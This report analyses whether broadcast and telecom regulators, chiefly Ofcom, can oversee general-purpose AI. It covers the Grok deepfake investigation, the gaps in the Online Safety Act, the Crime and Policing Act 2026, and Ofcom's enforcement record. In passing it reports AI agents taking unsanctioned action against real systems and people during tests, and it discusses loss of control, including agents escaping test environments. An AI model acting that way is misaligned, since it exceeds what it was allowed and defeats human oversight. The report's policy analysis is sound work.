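# Whether broadcast and telecom regulators can absorb oversight of general-purpose AI

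## What communications regulators do and what overseeing a general-purpose model takes

A communications regulator is a public authority that oversees broadcasting, telecommunications or both. Examples include Ofcom in the United Kingdom, the Bundesnetzagentur in Germany and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the United States. Many of these authorities now supervise online platforms too. Some governments have begun to give them work on artificial intelligence (AI), while others have set up separate AI bodies. The choice matters most for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Companies can build one such model into thousands of products in every industry, while most regulators have authority over only one.

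### The regulator's tools

Communications regulators decide who may use which radio frequencies, because transmitters interfere with one another. When governments opened their telephone monopolies to competition in the 1990s, regulators also had to protect new entrants from the former monopolist. *Regulator structure and mandate* (2020), a reference text on the Digital Regulation Platform run by the International Telecommunication Union and the World Bank, describes how countries first created specialist telecoms regulators and later merged them with broadcasting regulators as the two industries came to share the same networks. About a third of the world's regulators had this merged form in 2007, and over 70 per cent did by 2017.

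Ofcom combines many regulatory roles. According to the Institute for Government's *Ofcom*, an explainer from a London think tank, it replaced five regulators in 2003. Parliament and ministers then added on-demand video in 2010, the post in 2011, the BBC in 2017, video-sharing platforms in 2020 and, through the Online Safety Act of 2023, social media and search engines. The FCC has a narrower remit, which it describes as interstate and international communications by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable.

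Communications regulators' oldest tool is the licence. A radio station or mobile operator needs permission to use part of the spectrum, and the regulator attaches conditions to that permission and may auction it. Since the company cannot operate without the licence, the regulator knows who it is and can threaten to take the licence away. Rules can also require a particular technical standard. In 1987 European law reserved the 900 MHz band for GSM, then the new standard for mobile phones, and in 2009 the European Commission opened the band to other compatible systems. Regulators also set conditions of service, such as free emergency calls, and measure performance. The French regulator Arcep, for example, publishes the share of calls that last two minutes without a break. Television and radio must also follow content codes, such as the British "watershed", which keeps adult material off television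 until 9pm.

All of these rely on the power to demand information. Ofcom's *Statement* on information gathering traces its published policy on such demands back to 2005 and lists three statutes, on communications, wireless telegraphy and post, that require it to have one. Part 7 of the Online Safety Act, *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*, goes further. Under it, Ofcom can make a company generate information it does not yet hold, and can remotely watch the company's systems operate in real time. Ofcom can also require tests and demonstrations, and the technology lawyers' society SCL, in *Ofcom publishes final guidance on information gathering powers*, reports that Ofcom's guidance covers the use of datasets for that purpose. Ofcom can fine a company that breaks the Act's rules up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher,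 and can have a service blocked.

### How platforms came to them

In 2019 the British government asked the public whether a new body or an existing one should regulate harmful content online. In its initial response on the *Online Harms White Paper* (2020), the government preferred Ofcom because it already dealt with many of the large online companies and had experience with large numbers of small companies through spectrum licensing. Ministers also wanted to move quickly and avoid fragmenting regulation further. The full response, published that December, added that Ofcom could begin preparing before the law had passed. Some respondents had worried that the new duties would overwhelm an existing regulator, and suggested a temporary body instead.

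Other countries reasoned similarly. The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, requires each member state to name a coordinating authority. In SNV's *Overview* (2024), a table compiled at a Berlin think tank, 24 of the 27 are telecoms or media regulators, some with other duties. Denmark, Latvia and Luxembourg chose competition or consumer authorities. The OECD's *Looking forward* reports a 2024 survey in which 69.8 per cent of communications regulators had at least partial responsibility for services that run over other companies' networks, such as WhatsApp or Netflix, up from 60 per cent in 2021. The figure for AI and the "Internet of Things" combined was 67.4 per cent. That figure is weak evidence that regulators work on general-purpose models, because it includes connected gadgets and responsibilities shared with other bodies.

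The British plan of 2020 excluded companies that sell only to other businesses, on the ground that they have little opportunity to prevent harm to individuals. This is reasonable for a firm that rents out storage space. It applies less well to a company that trains an AI model and sells access to it, because the company's own decisions determine much of what the model can do before any customer uses it.

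### One model, many systems

An AI model is a trained program, made up of a very large set of numbers called parameters that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. An AI system is a product or service built by adding instructions, data, filters, an interface and often tools such as web search to a model. The distinction matters legally because the developer is responsible for duties attached to the model, but the company that deploys a system can be responsible for duties attached to that system.

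A model is general-purpose mostly because of how it is trained. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts general-purpose models with older, task-specific ones. A model that scores loan applications learns from past cases with known outcomes, and a new task usually requires a new model. A general-purpose language model learns by predicting missing words in huge quantities of text. To do this, it forms an internal representation of the text that can also be used for tasks it wasn't trained to perform. Customers can adapt the finished model without knowing how the developer made it or telling the developer how they use it.

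Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model to summarise loan files, a hospital uses the same model to draft discharge letters, and a chat app uses it to help teenagers with homework. The financial supervisor will ask whether the summaries disadvantage some applicants, the health regulator whether a letter omits an allergy, and the communications regulator what the app shows to children. All three may do their work well and never learn that the model can also find exploitable flaws in other people's software, because no loan officer asks it to and the homework app probably blocks such requests.

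The model had that ability before the bank signed its contract. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, argue that training establishes a model's capabilities, every system built on it inherits them, and no single application makes them visible. Companies downstream still matter, because their filters can keep a capability away from users, further training can strengthen it, and a connection to outside tools can let the model act on what it knows. But a regulator that examines the model only inside one of these products does so late and sees a small part of it.

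A frontier risk is a severe risk from the most capable models that is not confined to one industry. Examples include help with making weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control, meaning that people can no longer reliably correct a system or shut it down. Most general-purpose models are not at the frontier, since a model can do a wide range of tasks without doing them as well as the most capable models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two developers each disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The agents did so during capability tests, when no bank or hospital regulator would normally be present.

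Wang and colleagues start from the same generality and reach a nearly opposite conclusion about what to regulate. They argue that a rule for the model has to ignore how risks differ between uses such as lending and children's stories. It must rely on the model's size and the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. They would instead regulate uses and the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. This is persuasive for a biased loan decision, because the harm depends on the setting. It is harder to apply to a model that can help someone attack a power grid, because the request could come through almost any product. An authority can test for that capability before release, but can penalise the use only after someone has tried it.

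### The tasks of oversight

Whoever oversees a general-purpose model has a sequence of jobs to do, and failure at an early one spoils those that follow.

1. Know which models exist. A broadcaster has to apply for its frequency, so its regulator gets a register without trying. Training a model uses no frequency, and the authority needs some other signal, such as a duty on developers to notify it when training passes a set amount of computation.

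2. Obtain information: how the developer trained and tested the model, what safeguards it has, who can use it. Testing also requires access to the model itself, sometimes in a version that the public cannot buy.

3. Evaluate the model. Examiners of a loan-scoring model can compare its predictions with old cases whose outcomes they know, and a second team can repeat the exercise. A general-purpose model has no such answer key. Evaluators turn to benchmarks, often sets of multiple-choice questions, and Wang and colleagues call the link between these and performance on real tasks "quite tenuous". Frontier risks ask still more of the evaluator, who has to recognise a workable cyberattack or a dangerous laboratory procedure on sight.

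4. Order changes. An order to the chat app alters one product. An order to the developer, to retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards or hold back its release, can alter every product that depends on it. Timing counts here, because once a developer has put a model's parameters online for download, nobody can recall the copies.

5. Punish those who do not comply. This presupposes a company within reach, and the OECD notes that many internet services have neither an office nor a registration in the countries they serve. The EU's platform laws deal with the problem by applying wherever the users are in the EU.

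6. Receive incident reports. Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four parts: a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for silence. Without any one of them the duty is unenforceable in practice. European data protection law has all four, with a 72-hour deadline. A borrowed channel keeps its old trigger, however, so an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and moves no suspicious money may oblige nobody to report anything.

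7. Combine what different authorities see. If the same fault in the same model produces an odd loan summary, a wrong dose in a letter and a disturbing chat, three regulators may each record a minor incident. Schwab and colleagues, after mapping the rules of twenty jurisdictions, found no body whose function was to put such reports together.

### Sectoral, central and mixed arrangements

Under the sectoral model of oversight, existing regulators each handle AI within their own field. The model's advantage is that regulators already have a relationship with the firms they supervise. Schwab and colleagues observe that if a bank ignores a letter from the financial supervisor that licenses it, it can expect the supervisor to raise the matter at their next contact. Even non-binding guidance therefore has some force, and regulators can issue it without waiting for legislation. But a regulator's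 authority extends only to the firms it supervises.

Under the central model, one body oversees AI, or the most capable AI models, across all fields. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed something like this to the US Senate in May 2023, when he called for a new agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, written that summer, favoured an agency focused on AI over one that adds AI to older duties. It gave less support to licences, which the FCC and others have long issued, because they tend to protect the companies that already hold them. For scams and discrimination, where AI only makes familiar abuses easier, it treated existing agencies and laws as adequate.

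Mixtures of central and sectoral oversight are common. A central body may supervise the models while sector regulators supervise the systems. Or a government institute may test models but have no power to give orders, leaving regulators to act on its findings. A communications regulator can have a sectoral or a central role. It does sectoral work when it polices AI-generated material on social media. If the law also makes it responsible for AI in factories and hospitals, it takes on a central task with staff and habits that come from telecoms and broadcasting.

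### Five questions for any regulator

Whether a given authority can do this work depends first on its statute, which may cover the company that trained the model or only a broadcaster, platform or network operator that uses it.

Another question is what information a regulator can demand and whether it may run its own tests. A strong power may be limited to a narrow purpose. Ofcom, for instance, can watch a company's systems in real time, but only for information it needs for its online safety functions.

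An authority can have all the legal powers it needs but no staff who can design a model evaluation or interpret the results. Communications regulators employ spectrum engineers and specialists in broadcasting standards, whose expertise is in other fields.

Online platform supervision is the closest precedent for overseeing general-purpose AI, because it also gave existing regulators new statutes to apply to large foreign technology companies. The useful evidence is how soon the regulator opened cases after the law took effect, what it obtained from the companies, and whether they changed anything.

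Finally, some authority has to spot risks that cross sectors. If a bank, a hospital and a chat app all have trouble with the same model, that authority has to find out, and either it or another authority it can alert in time must have power over the developer.

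## United Kingdom: Ofcom, Grok and the limits of the Online Safety Act

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it in a separate app or on Musk's social network X, where it has its own account and answers requests in public. In early January 2026 reports spread that X users were having Grok turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Ofcom, which supervises X under the Online Safety Act, took up the case within days. It soon explained that the Act gave it no power over the same kind of illegal images when people made them in the separate app.

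### The investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026), set a firm deadline of 9 January. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's public case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), lists the questions: whether X had properly assessed the risks from illegal content and the risks to children, and whether it had done enough to protect people from both. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) adds that Ofcom would check whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. That duty matters for AI because it applies before a company adds an image generator to a social network, when the company can still hold the feature back.

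Three days into the investigation, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change and kept the case open. The following week it sent X legally binding demands for information, and it later sent more.

On 3 February, in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom (2026) announced that it was not investigating xAI. It could not examine how the standalone Grok created illegal images, because the Act did not cover this. It was still considering a narrower case about whether xAI's age checks kept children from pornography, and was demanding answers from the company about the risks of its service. On the same day the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, opened an investigation into both X and xAI. Data protection law applies to anyone who processes personal data, so the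 ICO could examine how xAI had developed Grok and how the two companies had deployed it.

Ofcom also tested the product. According to a timeline in Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom announced on 17 February a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which its researchers would use X and its Grok account through accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. An audit like this can show what users get from Grok on X with all of X's filters in place, but not what the underlying model would do without them.

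Ofcom has narrowed the investigation, according to the latest entry on the case page, dated 14 October 2026. It had found that accounts with no proof of age could, in certain circumstances, open pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. The flaw was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children without making any findings on it. Ofcom was still investigating whether X had met its duties on illegal content, including the duty to let users report it. It had not yet issued a provisional notice of contravention, the formal statement of its case, which a company may answer before a final decision. It hoped to publish another update "later this year".

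### Fast to open, slow to decide

Ofcom opened a formal investigation within a week of first contact. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January, two weeks after Ofcom, and the ICO followed a week later. Ofcom could also enforce its demands for information by fining companies that answered late, incompletely or inaccurately.

In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, asked what Grok had actually done with "nudification" and answered, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know". Ofcom needed its information powers to find out, which supports giving a regulator strong ones. His answer also means that Ofcom, which already supervised X, did not learn what an AI feature on X could do until people had used it to hurt others.

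It is hard to judge how much Ofcom contributed to X's change in January, because the company faced an international backlash at the same time. The repair to the age checks is better evidence of Ofcom's influence, because Ofcom found that problem through its own analysis, nobody was protesting about it, and X acted when Ofcom raised it.

Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional view. It told a House of Lords committee that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and let companies respond (quoted in Smith, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, 2026). Smith, who writes a blog on internet law, regards such delays as the usual result of leaving the detailed rules to a regulator. Sir Jeremy Wright, however, who was the responsible minister when the government first drew up the plans for the Act, told the same committee that the Act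 "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take" (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). That may prove true of X, but Ofcom's position on the standalone Grok follows from how the Act defines the services it covers.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT, but wrote it mainly for social media and search engines. The Act has no separate category for chatbots. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), published less than three weeks before the Grok case began, explains that a chatbot comes under the Act if it meets any of three tests.

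1. *Is it a user-to-user service?* This means an internet service on which one user may come across content that another user has made, uploaded or shared. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the examples of a group chat with a bot in it and a site where people publish chatbots they have designed for others to talk to. It is enough that other users could see the content, even if none does.

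2. *Is it a search service?* A service qualifies if it lets people search more than one website or database. A chatbot that looks things up on the live web when it answers will usually do so.

3. *Does it publish pornography?* A chatbot that can generate pornographic images, video or audio has to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children out.

The Act imposes no duties on a chatbot that meets none of these tests, whatever it produces, and even a chatbot that meets one has duties only for certain content. For a user-to-user service, that content is what users share with one another, and for a search service it is what people find through the search. The pornography rules require age checks and very little else.

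Politicians knew about this uncertainty before the Grok images appeared. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* reproduces a House of Commons exchange from November 2025 in which a minister said the government had commissioned work on any gaps in the law. The chair of the science committee replied that ministers and Ofcom had given the committee conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI.

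### The same image in three services

Suppose a man copies a colleague's photograph from her social media page and asks a chatbot for a sexual picture of her. Sharing such a picture without her consent is a crime in Britain, and creating or requesting one has also been a crime since 6 February 2026. The company's legal duties depend on which chatbot he uses, although his guilt does not.

X is a user-to-user service, and the Online Safety Act treats a picture made by Grok and posted there the same way as one made by a person. X must assess the risk of illegal pictures beforehand, take proportionate measures to stop people encountering them, remove them quickly once it knows of them, and give users an easy way to report them. If a picture is pornographic, X must also keep it away from children.

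The Act's application is less clear when the Grok account itself posts the picture in reply to the man's request. Winston Taylor argues that posts from an account the provider controls are not "user-generated" and so trigger no duty to act. But the Act also counts content that a user produces with an automated tool, provided that the user "applied" the tool, and a man who tells Grok what to draw has arguably done that. Ofcom describes people using the Grok account to create and share deepfakes, which fits this second reading. If the man then posts the picture from his own account, that post is user-generated.

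If the man uses a standalone chatbot with no search and no sharing, no other user can come across the picture there, so the duties on illegal content do not apply. If the chatbot can generate pornography, the provider has to check ages, but the man is an adult, so he passes the check and gets his picture. If the chatbot will produce a picture of the colleague in her underwear but nothing pornographic, its provider has no duties under the Act. If he later uploads the picture to X, X will have to deal with it, but the company whose model made it still will not have to.

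*A chatbot that searches the web* is a search service, so its provider has to assess and reduce the risk that people find illegal content through it. If the chatbot finds an existing picture of the colleague online and shows it to the man, these duties apply. If it generates a new picture without searching, Ofcom says the duties generally don't cover that picture, even though the provider is regulated.

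Lawyers disagree about the cases in between, such as a chatbot that finds photographs of the colleague online and makes a new image out of them. Rei-Anderson (2026) argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that search duties cover at most what the search finds, and perhaps not even that, because the Act defines search results as answers to "a search request made by the user" and a chatbot often runs searches the user did not request. Winston Taylor points out that the definition is not confined to copies of other people's material, so it could include material the chatbot has composed. The firm also doubts whether a chatbot that uses another company's search engine has enough control over it to count as a search service.

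All three services could use the same model. The company that trained the model has duties under the Act only if it also runs a service that meets one of the tests, and even then the duties concern what appears on that service.

### The 2026 power and the consultation

In February 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make every chatbot provider follow the Act's rules on illegal content, DW reported. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) dates the resulting law, the Crime and Policing Act, to 29 April.

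Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a minister to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, but the 2026 Act did not itself put any new duty on standalone chatbots. The power has two purposes. One is to reduce the risk of harm to individuals in the UK from illegal AI-generated content. The other is to reduce the risk from people using AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most serious, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and intimate image abuse.

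The power is broad within those purposes. An AI service is defined as any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. Ministers can require providers of such services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to handle reports and complaints, as social networks and search engines already must. They can also require providers to report child abuse material and pay fees to Ofcom. They can extend Ofcom's powers to demand information, investigate and fine, and can extend the rules to cover foreign services with links to the UK.

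On 8 December 2026 the government began consulting on how to use this power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) describes possible targets including image, video and audio generators and "tools that act on a user's behalf", which would include AI agents. Providers would have to assess and reduce the likelihood that their service generates illegal material. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year.

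Ofcom will therefore have waited at least a year, and perhaps nearly two, for power over a service that it was already questioning in January 2026. This was the quick route, since a minister can make regulations without passing another bill. The original Act is not fully implemented either, and Woodhouse (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, expects it to be by mid-2027.

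Rei-Anderson doubts that an extension of this kind can work. The Online Safety Act is about limiting the spread of content. Its risk assessments cover how easily, quickly and widely material may spread, but a picture in a private chat has not spread. A provider might comply by monitoring individual conversations, which would intrude on users' privacy. A website that hosts thousands of AI models for download might have to examine each one.

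Rei-Anderson wrote in February, before Parliament had settled the wording. The new section addresses part of the objection, because it lets ministers impose duties that are only "similar" to the old ones and apply them to the design and operation of an AI service. A duty to test an image generator before launch, and to block the requests that get through, would make sense for a chatbot, unlike a duty to take down posts. It is unknown whether the regulations will be that specific, and the worry about private conversations remains.

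### The maximum fine

Under the proposals, an AI provider that broke the rules would face the same maximum fine as X faces now:

maximum fine = the greater of £18 million and 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its revenue, whichever is greater, so the percentage sets the maximum only when revenue exceeds £180 million. For a small provider with revenue of £60 million, the maximum is £18 million, or 30 per cent of its revenue. For a provider with revenue of £4 billion, it is £400 million. Because the formula uses revenue, an AI company's losses do not lower the maximum, though Ofcom can choose to fine less.

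### Frontier risks under the new power

The power covers only illegal content and the use of a service for a priority offence. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, another law firm's commentary, calls the measures "notably limited to illegal conduct". They therefore leave out some of what worries parents. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. A chatbot can make a lonely teenager more isolated without producing anything illegal. The duties that ministers may extend to AI services under the section do not include the Act's separate duties to protect children from harmful but lawful content.

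Help with weapons is the frontier risk that comes closest to being covered. Someone who uses a chatbot to prepare a chemical attack is using an AI service to facilitate terrorism. Regulations could make the provider assess and reduce that risk, and a conscientious provider would then have to find out how much information about chemical weapons its model can provide. But much of what a weapon-maker needs to ask is ordinary chemistry, which is lawful to ask about and explain.

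Intent is a further problem because most serious crimes require it. Winston Taylor notes that the Online Safety Act does not settle whether a chatbot can have intent, or whether a company should attribute the bot's conduct to its provider or its user. Without intent, a dangerous answer may not be "illegal content". The power's second purpose partly avoids this problem, because there the intent can be the user's. But a provider often can't tell a terrorist's question from a student's, so the sensible precaution is to find out what the model can do and restrict the dangerous parts for everyone, which a law about offences does not clearly require.

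The power is less suited to cyberattacks. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings, the power covers the chatbot's help because fraud is an offence. But a model that can find unknown flaws in a power station's software is dangerous before anyone has committed an offence with it. The power also covers only harm to individuals. The Online Safety Act defines harm as physical or psychological, and section 248 forbids ministers to change that definition. A blackout could qualify because it could injure people, but the theft of a company's designs would probably fall outside the power.

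Loss of control is almost entirely outside the power. An AI agent that breaks out of a developer's test environment is not helping a user to commit a crime, and it may produce no illegal content. The consultation does mention agents, but as services that might generate illegal material or assist an offender. The definition of an AI service also excludes the most important period, when the developer is still testing a model in-house, because the model is not yet an internet service. The agents in the July 2026 incidents were undergoing such tests.

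Ofcom's information powers would have the same limit, because section 248 extends them to AI services only "so far as relating to provision made by the regulations". Ofcom could order a chatbot company to show how it stops its model from producing child abuse images, but it would have no clear basis for demanding the company's test results on hacking, even if the same document covered both.

The power could still apply to developers that sell other firms online access to their models to build into products, because they appear to be running an "internet service" that can generate AI content. If the regulations use the full definition, Ofcom would gain authority over developers that the government's 2020 plan would have excluded because they sell only to other businesses. That authority would concern illegal content, and ministers may exempt any kind of service.

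The Crime and Policing Act does deal with what a model can do in one area. It makes AI tools for generating child abuse images illegal, even if no one has used them. Without an exemption, testers could commit an offence by possessing the tools they wanted to examine. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have a defence, and that a minister can authorise other organisations to hold the tools to test what they can do. Section 248 contains no equivalent ban or testing provision for weapons, hacking or loss of control.

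## United Kingdom: Ofcom's platform enforcement record and the separate AI Security Institute

Ofcom will have been enforcing the Online Safety Act for more than two years by the time ministers extend it to AI chatbots. So far it has got many pornography sites to check visitors' ages. It has fined small companies, mostly abroad, and few of them have paid. It has dealt with the largest platforms mainly by negotiation. The government's specialists in testing AI models work at the separate AI Security Institute, which cannot order companies to do anything.

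### From royal assent to enforcement

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but the first duties did not apply until January 2025. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) began that month with companies that publish pornography themselves. The much broader duties on illegal content followed in March 2025 and those on protecting children in July, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025). Ofcom's *Safety technology* page shows that the register of services with additional duties came out only on 30 June 2026.

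Ofcom spent much of this time writing codes of practice. The Act states its duties in general terms, such as taking proportionate measures against illegal content, and a code sets out what a company can do to comply. Its codes and guidance on protecting children alone contain 40 measures. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that without a code Ofcom has nothing to measure a company's response against, and so cannot take enforcement action. This approach is reasonable for social networks, which change their basic design slowly, but it would suit AI developers less well because they can release several new models in fifteen months.

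By October 2025 Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps, according to SCL. The number of services investigated had risen to nearly 100 by the end of March 2026, and Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) shows that more than 80 of them were pornography sites. The Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 services, according to Digital Watch's *UK's Ofcom prioritises child protection and AI moderation under Online Safety Act*, so Ofcom had formally investigated about one in a thousand.

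Pornography sites are an obvious place to start enforcement, because an investigator can open a site and see whether it asks for proof of age. Checking whether a social network has done enough to reduce illegal images is much harder, because the evidence is inside the company. Compliance with any duty on a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities would be hard to check for the same reason.

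### Fines on small sites

Ofcom typically imposes a large fine for having no effective age check and a smaller one for ignoring its questions, and it can then add a daily penalty. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom keeps busy with online safety investigations* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a pornography company called 8579 LLC faced a further £1,000 for every day it went without checks. Even a short breach can lead to a large fine. Youngtek Solutions broke the rules for two months in the summer of 2025 and was fined £600,000 the next May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications fined Youngtek Solutions GBP 600'000 and issued confirmation decision* (2026). The fines continued through the summer of 2026. McGrady's *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'* (2026), published in the adult industry's trade press, reports one of them, and Ofcom (2026)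 announced another in September.

| Provider | Ofcom's fine | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVS Group (18 pornography sites) | £1 million, plus £50,000 for unanswered information requests | December 2025 | Ofcom |
| 8579 LLC (pornography) | £1.35 million, plus £50,000 for an unanswered request | February 2026 | Lewis Silkin |
| Kick Online Entertainment (pornography) | £800,000, plus £30,000 for an unanswered request | February 2026 | Lewis Silkin |
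| 4chan (anonymous image board) | £450,000 over age checks, plus £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal content | March 2026 | Ofcom |
| An online suicide forum | £950,000 | May 2026 | Ofcom |
| Youngtek Solutions | £600,000 | May 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Operator of Fapello.com | £630,000 | July 2026 | McGrady |
| A pornography provider | £700,000, plus £30,000 for an unanswered request | September 2026 | Ofcom |

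These fines total about £6.7 million. AVS Group introduced age checks after its fine, as did the site that Ofcom fined in September. File-sharing services, which Ofcom pursued separately, began using automated tools to detect child abuse material. Other providers withdrew from Britain, and Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator closed investigations for that reason.

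Ofcom has also taken action against one AI company in this group, Novi, which runs a companion chatbot. The case concerned age checks.

### Companies that do not pay

By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid anything, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the House of Lords, gives these figures and explains why the fines are hard to collect. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, Ofcom has to find people and property in another country and hope that the courts there will recognise a British judgment. Some companies have deliberately incorporated in places where they need to disclose very little about themselves.

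By the end of June, Ofcom had imposed fines totalling £6.1 million on nine companies that were abroad or did not state where they were based (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). In August, it declined to tell the person who asked how much it had received, saying that the law prevented it from disclosing information about particular businesses.

Ofcom has no such trouble with the industries it has long regulated. In the year to March 2026 it collected £47.1 million in penalties across all its work, more than half of it from telecoms companies, according to Ofcom's *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026). It fined Royal Mail £21 million for late letters, about three times the total of all its online safety fines. These companies have networks, vans and offices in Britain, and many need Ofcom's permission to operate.

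4chan, by contrast, is American and has openly refused to cooperate. Its lawyers have said it will not pay. In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that the Act violates their right to free speech.

Ofcom's remaining option is to ask a court for "business disruption measures", orders that make other companies stop serving a site, for example by cutting off its payments or blocking access from the UK. Griffiths listed several weaknesses in this power. Ofcom has to show that the breach is continuing, so a site that blocks British visitors can escape an order and reopen later. Ofcom cannot get an order merely because a company has not paid its fine. An urgent, interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order a company to take temporary action when a risk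 is urgent and serious.

Ofcom's ordinary process can take more than a year to reach a fine. It opened its investigation into the suicide forum in April 2025 and fined the provider in May 2026. It then said it would prepare an application to block the forum if the provider still did not comply.

Ofcom's enforcement record is a better guide to how AI regulation would work against small developers abroad that publish their models for anyone to download than against the largest companies. The companies with the most capable Western models are large and several have offices in London, so they would probably pay a fine, as Griffiths expects the biggest technology companies to do. Blocking would help less against the small developers than against a pornography site, because it keeps British users away from a website but doesn't stop someone in another country from downloading the model and using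 it to attack a British hospital.

### The largest platforms

X, Reddit, TikTok, Discord, several other large services and the most popular dating apps have introduced age checks since the Act took effect. Snapchat improved its assessment of the risks from illegal content after Ofcom's enforcement team intervened, and agreed to new safety measures. In March 2026 Ofcom wrote to the six services that British children use most, including YouTube, Instagram and Roblox, and demanded better age limits, protection against grooming, safer feeds and an end to testing products on children. X has begun sending Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terrorist content that users flag.

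Ofcom obtained these changes largely without fines. The companies it has fined are mostly pornography providers, and Griffiths acknowledged that much of the early enforcement had focused on smaller services. Ofcom has since begun opening formal cases against bigger companies. GRC Report, a compliance news site, lists investigations involving X and TikTok, and Ofcom opened one into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, in September 2026 (Ofcom, 2026).

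Large companies can also resist enforcement in ways that a small forum cannot. Cheshire told MPs in October that Meta had sued Ofcom three times, and that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week, "one of two against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X". An AI developer worth hundreds of billions of pounds could do the same.

It is less clear that the new measures have made children safer. Visits to pornography sites from the UK have fallen by a third since July 2025, but Ofcom was still assessing how much of that fall reflected fewer children seeing pornography. The count would also fall if adults stayed away to avoid showing identification, or disguised their location. At a hearing in November 2026, the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee cited Ofcom research that measured children's exposure to harmful content more directly. It found no significant change nine months after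 the duties to protect children took effect.

Her committee had opened an inquiry into the Act in July, after hearing evidence that it was "not working as well as it should" (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK online safety regime and regulator face new parliamentary scrutiny*). Nine months is a short time to change what children see online. Still, Ofcom's best results concern whether companies adopted a particular measure, and it has much less evidence about the harm those measures are meant to prevent. A regulator of frontier AI would find such evidence even harder to gather, because the harms it most wants to prevent are rare and may not yet have happened.

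### Staff, budget and fees

Ofcom had the equivalent of 1,676 full-time staff in March 2026, across all its work from broadband to the post. Cheshire put the number added for online safety at 450. If all 450 worked only on online safety, each would oversee more than 220 services. He thinks Ofcom is about the right size but will need more people for online safety, particularly to enforce a planned social media ban. Ofcom would therefore already be recruiting for other work when any new duties for AI chatbots began.

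Ofcom says its online safety budget rose from £41.6 million in 2022/23 to £72.6 million in 2025/26. In its accounts for the latest year, it attributes £88.8 million to online safety, probably because that figure includes a share of common costs such as offices and computers. That is still less than £900 for each service in scope.

Those accounts break staff down by grade rather than profession, so they do not show how many are engineers or data scientists. Ofcom has set up a data and intelligence team for online safety, and its graduate scheme includes places in economics, policy and spectrum engineering. In 2024/25 it spent more than usual on temporary staff because it was short of certain online safety skills. None of this suggests that Ofcom has many people who could test a frontier model.

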